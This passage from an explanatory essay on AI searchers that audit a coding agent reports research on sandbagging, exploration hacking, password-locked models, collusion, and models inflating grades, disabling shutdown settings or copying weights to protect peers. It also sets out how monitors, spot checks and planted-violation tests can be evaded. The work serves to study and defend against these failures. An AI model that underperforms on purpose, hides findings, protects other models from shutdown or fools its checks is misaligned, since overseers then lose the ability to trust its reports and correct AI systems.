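A related searcher also has an advantage because it interprets vague requests the way the target does. An unrelated searcher may spend much of its effort on requests that the target handles well. However, there is little evidence that a model predicts its own behaviour better than others can. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries, but that is a different skill from predicting its own mistakes, and a related reader helped in only one of Denamganaï's two models.

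The copy's advantage over an outsider, even if large, is greatest at the start. Suppose a target has 100 violations, 20 of them in a blind spot it shares with its copy. The copy finds 80% of the violations outside the blind spot and none inside it, while an outsider finds 40% of both kinds. The copy finds 64 in its first search and the outsider would find 40, so a developer who can run only one search should use the copy.

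After the developer fixes those 64, 36 remain, and 20 of them are in the shared blind spot. If the copy searches again and finds the same share of the violations it can see, it finds about 13 more. The outsider finds about 14, despite being half as good at finding the violations that both can see. The outsider's lead grows from then on, because the copy can never find the 20 in the blind spot.

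## Searchers that hold back or collude

The copy in that example misses 20 violations because it can't see them. A searcher could also find those violations and leave them out of its report, and the developer would receive the same list. This is *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below one's ability. In *collusion*, two or more of the searcher, target and checker cooperate to hide violations from the people relying on them. They may exchange messages or act alike without communicating.

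### What it takes to hold back

Sandbagging requires a motive, knowledge of when holding back matters, and the ability to do it consistently, whereas a blind spot requires only ignorance. Suppose a copy of the coding agent discovers that a request to free up disk space makes the agent delete photographs through a junction. To hide this on purpose, the copy must prefer that the agent pass, recognise that this search could affect the agent's release, and leave out the junction in every run, because a single slip would give the developer an example of the violation.

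Collusion works only if every party that could expose the violation holds back. The searcher and target might be able to persuade a checker that is another copy of the agent to overlook a missing photograph, but they can't persuade a program that compares lists of files.

A searcher may underperform with a harmless motive or with none at all. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer can cause underperformance by accident, for instance through training that was meant to remove a dangerous ability but only hid it. Models also deliberately give wrong answers to dangerous questions to avoid helping someone do harm. A searcher with strong safety training might submit weak attacks for the same reason.

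### Models told to underperform

Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term "sandbagging" for AI models in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model then missed questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. This showed that a model could underperform on request, but the researchers had given it the reason to do so and specified when. In another experiment, which left more for the model to decide, researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

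Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* studied sandbagging on research tasks rather than exam questions. The researchers told Claude models to do badly on 16 machine-learning tasks without looking suspicious. In one task, the model had to build a program to tell favourable book reviews from unfavourable ones. A second Claude model, usually a weaker one, read the transcript and rated how suspicious it looked on a scale of 1 to 10.

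Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this only after seeing an example of a successful attempt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need one. When 3.7 Sonnet was given an example, it performed about as well as an ordinary 3.5 Sonnet and looked no more suspicious, so the sabotage cancelled the improvement between the two models. The monitors caught few of the sabotaged runs at a false-alarm rate human reviewers could handle, such as 5%.

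Anthropic was not yet worried, because a person reading the work would have noticed. In a talk with the same title, Gasteiger (2025) added that the models were not yet good at targeting complex research. But both models are now long out of date. The researchers also used only prompts, so the results are a lower bound on what those models could do.

### The UK auditing games

The UK's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging when someone was trying to fool them. In the main game Taylor and colleagues describe, a red team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion, such as switching languages halfway through their reasoning. A blue team then had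 to identify the sandbaggers.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged one sandbagger and all three honest models, and declared itself confident that the only model fit for release was the other sandbagger. (The rules rewarded firm verdicts, so the team probably overstated its confidence.)

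The third honest model was a small model padded to look larger, and the blue team already had a copy of that small model as a trusted reference. The team expected more of a large model, so it mistook the model's ordinary failures for signs of deceit. A developer can make the same mistake when examining a disappointing search, because poor work by a weak searcher looks much like sabotage by a strong one.

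Linear probes had flagged the sandbagging model that the team cleared, but the team couldn't establish that the probes were detecting deception. The odd habits also triggered the probes in an honest model.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. The team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the suspect model improved on the whole test. The sandbagger that the team had cleared improved sharply on test after test, and the team's estimate that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

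That brought the score to only two out of five. The other sandbagger held back only on hacking tests. The team had lowered its suspicion of that model to 49% and ran out of time before training it on a hacking test. Later analysis showed that training on a single example would have raised the model's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

The method also raised false alarms because honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves. Training on a correct example was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a better searcher, since the training helps whether or not the model was sandbagging.

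These results can't provide general detection rates because the exercise had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game. The red team had also trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they could underperform without writing out any reasoning about it for the blue team to read.

### Recovering a hidden ability

The password method comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. It takes a set of problems x and trains one model on two kinds of example:

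{(x, weak answer to x)} and {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

The model learns to answer well when the prompt includes the password and badly when it doesn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers included a wrong password so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one. They could then use the password to confirm that the model still had the ability, which is impossible with a model that hides an ability on its own.

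*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) recounts that reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability without the password. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A little training can make a large difference because a locked model only has to start using an ability it already has, rather than learn a new one. This also explains why one worked solution was enough in the auditing games.

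Both kinds of training need a person or program that can recognise a good answer. A developer can train a searcher on targets whose violations are known, using correct reports as examples. If the searcher has been holding back in general, it should improve on other targets too. But in the auditing games, training on one kind of test did not reliably expose a model that underperformed only on another. A searcher that stays silent only about junctions might learn nothing relevant from examples about misleading file names.

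The quality of the examples matters as well. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes an attempt to train away sandbagging. With a very weak supervisor, the share of the model's true ability that training recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics questions, and from 99% to 60% on science questions. In some runs, training on examples reduced the sandbagging, but later reinforcement learning brought part of it back because the model learned to answer correctly in training and still hold back in use. Training and use therefore have to be indistinguishable to the model, even in the format of its prompts. That is hard to arrange for a searcher if only its training targets contain planted violations.

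### Resisting training by never trying

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good answer only if the model produces one. Jang and colleagues call it *exploration hacking* when a model deliberately changes what it tries during training to influence the result.

One widely used algorithm, GRPO, shows how this works. The model attempts the same problem several times, and attempt i receives a score of

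Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, so no attempt has a positive score and the algorithm learns nothing from the problem.

A model must be very consistent to resist in this way. If it slips and answers well in 1% of attempts, it will produce about 100 good answers in 10,000 attempts, and training can build on those. To have even a 50% chance of producing no good answers in 10,000 attempts, it must slip less than about once in 14,000.

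Jang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model, could keep underperforming during reinforcement learning. When they only told it to underperform, reinforcement learning restored its full performance on one programming test within 100 training steps. When they first trained it to underperform, its performance stayed low for more than 500 steps. Another version underperformed on coding tasks only when there was a sign of a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of the checks without the sign and about 20% with it, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the 20%.

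Supervised training worked where reinforcement learning had failed because it supplies good answers instead of relying on the model to produce them. About 100 steps of training on correct solutions restored the coding model's performance. Those solutions came from a smaller model, which suggests that a developer may not need an expert to write them. Partial credit also helps, because if a program awards points for each check that an attempt passes, the attempts in a group will usually earn different rewards, and reinforcement learning can use those differences to improve the model. A developer could likewise give a searcher some credit for a near miss, such as a request that leads the coding agent to open a folder outside the project without deleting anything.

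The researchers built these models to resist training, so they also asked whether leading models would resist unprompted. A model would have to recognise that it was in training, be inclined to think about the consequences, form a plan, carry it out, and persist as training pushed against it. When the researchers told models only that they were in training, deliberate resistance was rare. When they also supplied a motive and a plan, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points.

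In another version, models learned about their training by reading files. Across 12 models, a judge model classified 23% of runs as exploration hacking when the files gave full information, and 18% when they gave the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack a natural inclination to resist training, since many reasoned about the situation and then did nothing. But 18% is not negligible, even if a model did the classifying and the situation was contrived. The experiment didn't include any actual training, so it couldn't show whether the models would have sustained this behavior.

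### What silence costs a searcher

Suppose a developer trains a searcher on a version of the coding agent with 20 planted violations, and gives it one point for every witness that a program confirms. The agent also has a natural violation that involves a junction and that nobody knows about. The searcher finds all 21 violations but reports only the 20 planted ones.

The developer measures a recall of 100%. The searcher then examines the release version, which has no planted violations, and reports nothing. Because the searcher's recall for the one remaining violation is zero, this result is worthless as evidence of safety, even though it would count as excellent evidence under the formula for null results.

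The reward does give the searcher some reason to report the junction. The program will confirm the witness even though nobody expected it, so a run that includes the junction earns 21 points and a run that leaves it out earns 20. If the searcher reports the junction with probability q in each run, its average reward is 20 + q. Training should therefore make reporting it more common.

How strongly it does so depends on how often the searcher already reports the junction. In a simple model, a single adjustable number θ controls the choice, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward then changes with θ at the rate

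dq/dθ = q(1 − q)

The rate is 0.25 if the searcher reports the junction half the time and about 0.000001 if it does so once in a million runs. Silence therefore carries a heavy penalty for a searcher that sometimes reports the junction and almost none for one that never does.

If the searcher had omitted a planted violation, the developer would have noticed and could have trained it on the missing report. Nobody can write that training example for the junction. Anthropic makes a similar point about automated researchers. When its monitors picked the best of five transcripts, they chose honest work 1.5 to 3 times as often as chance would, so they could create some pressure against sandbagging. But training can't remove sandbagging from tasks where nobody can measure success. A search for unknown violations is partly such a task, because a program can confirm a witness but not that the list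 of witnesses is complete.

A poor checker makes the incentive worse, as it does in self-play. Suppose the program is replaced by a judge model that wrongly rejects reports that involve junctions. If the searcher loses a point for each false alarm, it learns to leave junctions out, even though it never had a motive to conceal anything.

Once the searcher is in use, even a well-designed reward stops shaping its behaviour unless training continues. But it is hard for a searcher to keep withholding only some of its findings. Anthropic notes that a model would have to hold back on all closely related tasks, or someone comparing its transcripts could notice the inconsistency. For example, a searcher that reports links leading outside the project on one operating system but never mentions junctions, a similar kind of link, on another would be worth investigating.

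### Whether differing systems would collude

If one searcher might not report violations it finds, a developer can use several, but this helps only if they don't collude. Some researchers think collusion is likely among very capable systems, since all of them may gain by cooperating against the people who check them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that such collusion is avoidable, even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and understand their shared situation. It becomes harder as the systems grow more numerous and differ more in their training, information and tasks, and harder still if one honest report can expose the rest. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary engineering reasons to build systems this way, because using several sources of proposals and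 several critics improves the answers, and each system needs only the information relevant to its task. A later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI.

As with honest misses, adding auditors helps only if they differ from one another. If ten auditors each have a 20% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 89% if they decide independently, but only 20% if they are copies that all reach the same decision.

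Critics reply that copies with shared aims can collude without communicating. Two copies of the coding agent have the same weights, so given similar information they will tend to reach the same conclusion about whether to report the junction. Each can also work out that the other is reasoning the same way, and stay silent because it expects the other to. Limiting their messages doesn't prevent this, and may be difficult in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, set up their own message board.

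Giving the systems different aims does not always prevent collusion either. Suppose one system wants to fill a warehouse with paperclips and another wants to fill it with stamps. Both would still rather avoid a shutdown and split the warehouse than lose it altogether. They would have nothing to bargain over only if each valued the other's loss as much as its own gain.

One answer is to count all copies of a model as a single source and have systems with different origins do the checking. Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him, but his claim doesn't show that any particular arrangement works either. Debate between two copies of one model meets few of the conditions, and some people who accept the argument for large, varied groups still expect collusion in two-player games between superintelligent systems. The audit of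 Mythos 5.1 also met few of the conditions, since its investigators and its judge were all versions of Mythos 5.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that models sometimes shield each other without being asked to. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the scenarios in detail. The tested model worked for a fictional company and had to grade the answers of a second AI agent, its "peer". The peer's answers deserved to fail, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, such as 80%. A memory file described the two agents' interactions in 47 earlier rounds of games about trust and sharing.

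The researchers counted how often the model inflated the grade past the threshold, then subtracted how often it did so when nobody had mentioned a shutdown. In other scenarios, the model could switch off the shutdown setting, or copy the peer's weights to another server despite instructions to leave or delete them. All eight models protected the peer in some way, with rates as high as 99%. They did so more for peers that had cooperated with them before, but also to some extent for peers that had not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer.

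This is worrying for anyone who uses one model to check another, whatever the cause, because a grader that passes a failing agent does what a colluding checker would do. But the peer played no part in it, so the experiments show one model favouring another, not an agreement between the two.

The motive is much less clear. Potter and colleagues, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest it might be patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

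*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, makes solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. It repeated the main tests on five models and confirmed that they favoured peers, especially cooperative ones, though some rates differed considerably from the original results. It then tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI peer, who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the person and the AI to a similar extent, with no significant difference. With 50 to 100 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference but should have detected a strong loyalty to other AI systems.

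The replication doesn't establish why models protect their peers. In one family of open models, the smaller ones generally did so more often, which doesn't fit the idea that more capable models scheme more. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often and GPT-5.2 less often. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, it nearly always acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and offered a justification, so it hadn't simply misunderstood them, though the stated justification may not be the real cause.

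Some of the behaviour might also be ordinary caution. An employee told to clear a disk might hesitate to destroy the only copy of something that looked valuable. The follow-up study tests this by replacing the peer's weights with a database of customer transactions. Another test gives the model an AI peer and a human partner with equally good records and lets it save a file for only one of them. A third test changes the peer's model family. These comparisons can separate loyalty to AI systems from care for colleagues or for valuable files, which the original experiments could not. The follow-up also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two coding tools that people use for real work, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' own software.

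### Safeguards and what they assume

The usual first defence is to give the searcher and the target opposed rewards, as in self-play. This assumes that reward determines what each system does. Suppose a confirmed report earns the searcher one point and leads to the target's shutdown, but the searcher has an aim of its own that makes the shutdown as bad as losing two points. The searcher then does better by staying silent, even though the two systems' rewards are strictly opposed. Training should weaken such an aim if it loses the searcher points, but only if the searcher sometimes acts against it.

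Using unrelated models assumes that systems from different developers don't share the aim that leads a searcher to stay silent. That seems more plausible than assuming they share no blind spots, but the evidence on protecting people is a reason for some caution. If models protect others because they have all learned to avoid causing harm, a grader from another company may protect the target just as readily.

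A developer can also hide who produced the work. This assumes that the searcher can't recognise the author from its style, which is doubtful because GPT-4 could often pick out its own summaries. Hiding the name also does little about self-attribution bias. It may be more useful to hide what will happen to the author. The peer experiments measured grade inflation against the grades given when nobody had mentioned a shutdown. A grader has no reason to prevent a shutdown that it doesn't know about and can't guess.

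Testing a searcher with planted violations relies on it being unable to tell them from natural ones. Suppose it finds everything but hides whatever it believes to be natural, and it recognises a planted violation as planted 90% of the time. With 20 planted violations, it has only a 12% chance of reporting them all (0.9^20), so the developer will probably notice that some are missing. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Planted violations often have recognisable traces, so a developer should first check whether the searcher can sort them from natural ones when asked, although a searcher that is holding back might fail this test on purpose. The searcher may also have failed to find a missing violation rather than hidden it. Training it on a correct report of that violation can help to distinguish the two cases, with the same risk of false alarms as in the auditing games.

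Human spot checks depend on people looking in the right places and recognising violations. If 1% of the runs the searcher cleared contain violations, a person who reads 100 cleared runs at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one violating run, and reading 300 raises this to 95%. If only one cleared run in 10,000 contains a violation, the chance of seeing one by reading 100 is about 1%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching widespread concealment than a single omission.

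People can do better with help from an auditing agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with one to examine models, including three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But those saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, whereas the blue team in the UK games faced models built to fool it and cleared one of them for release.
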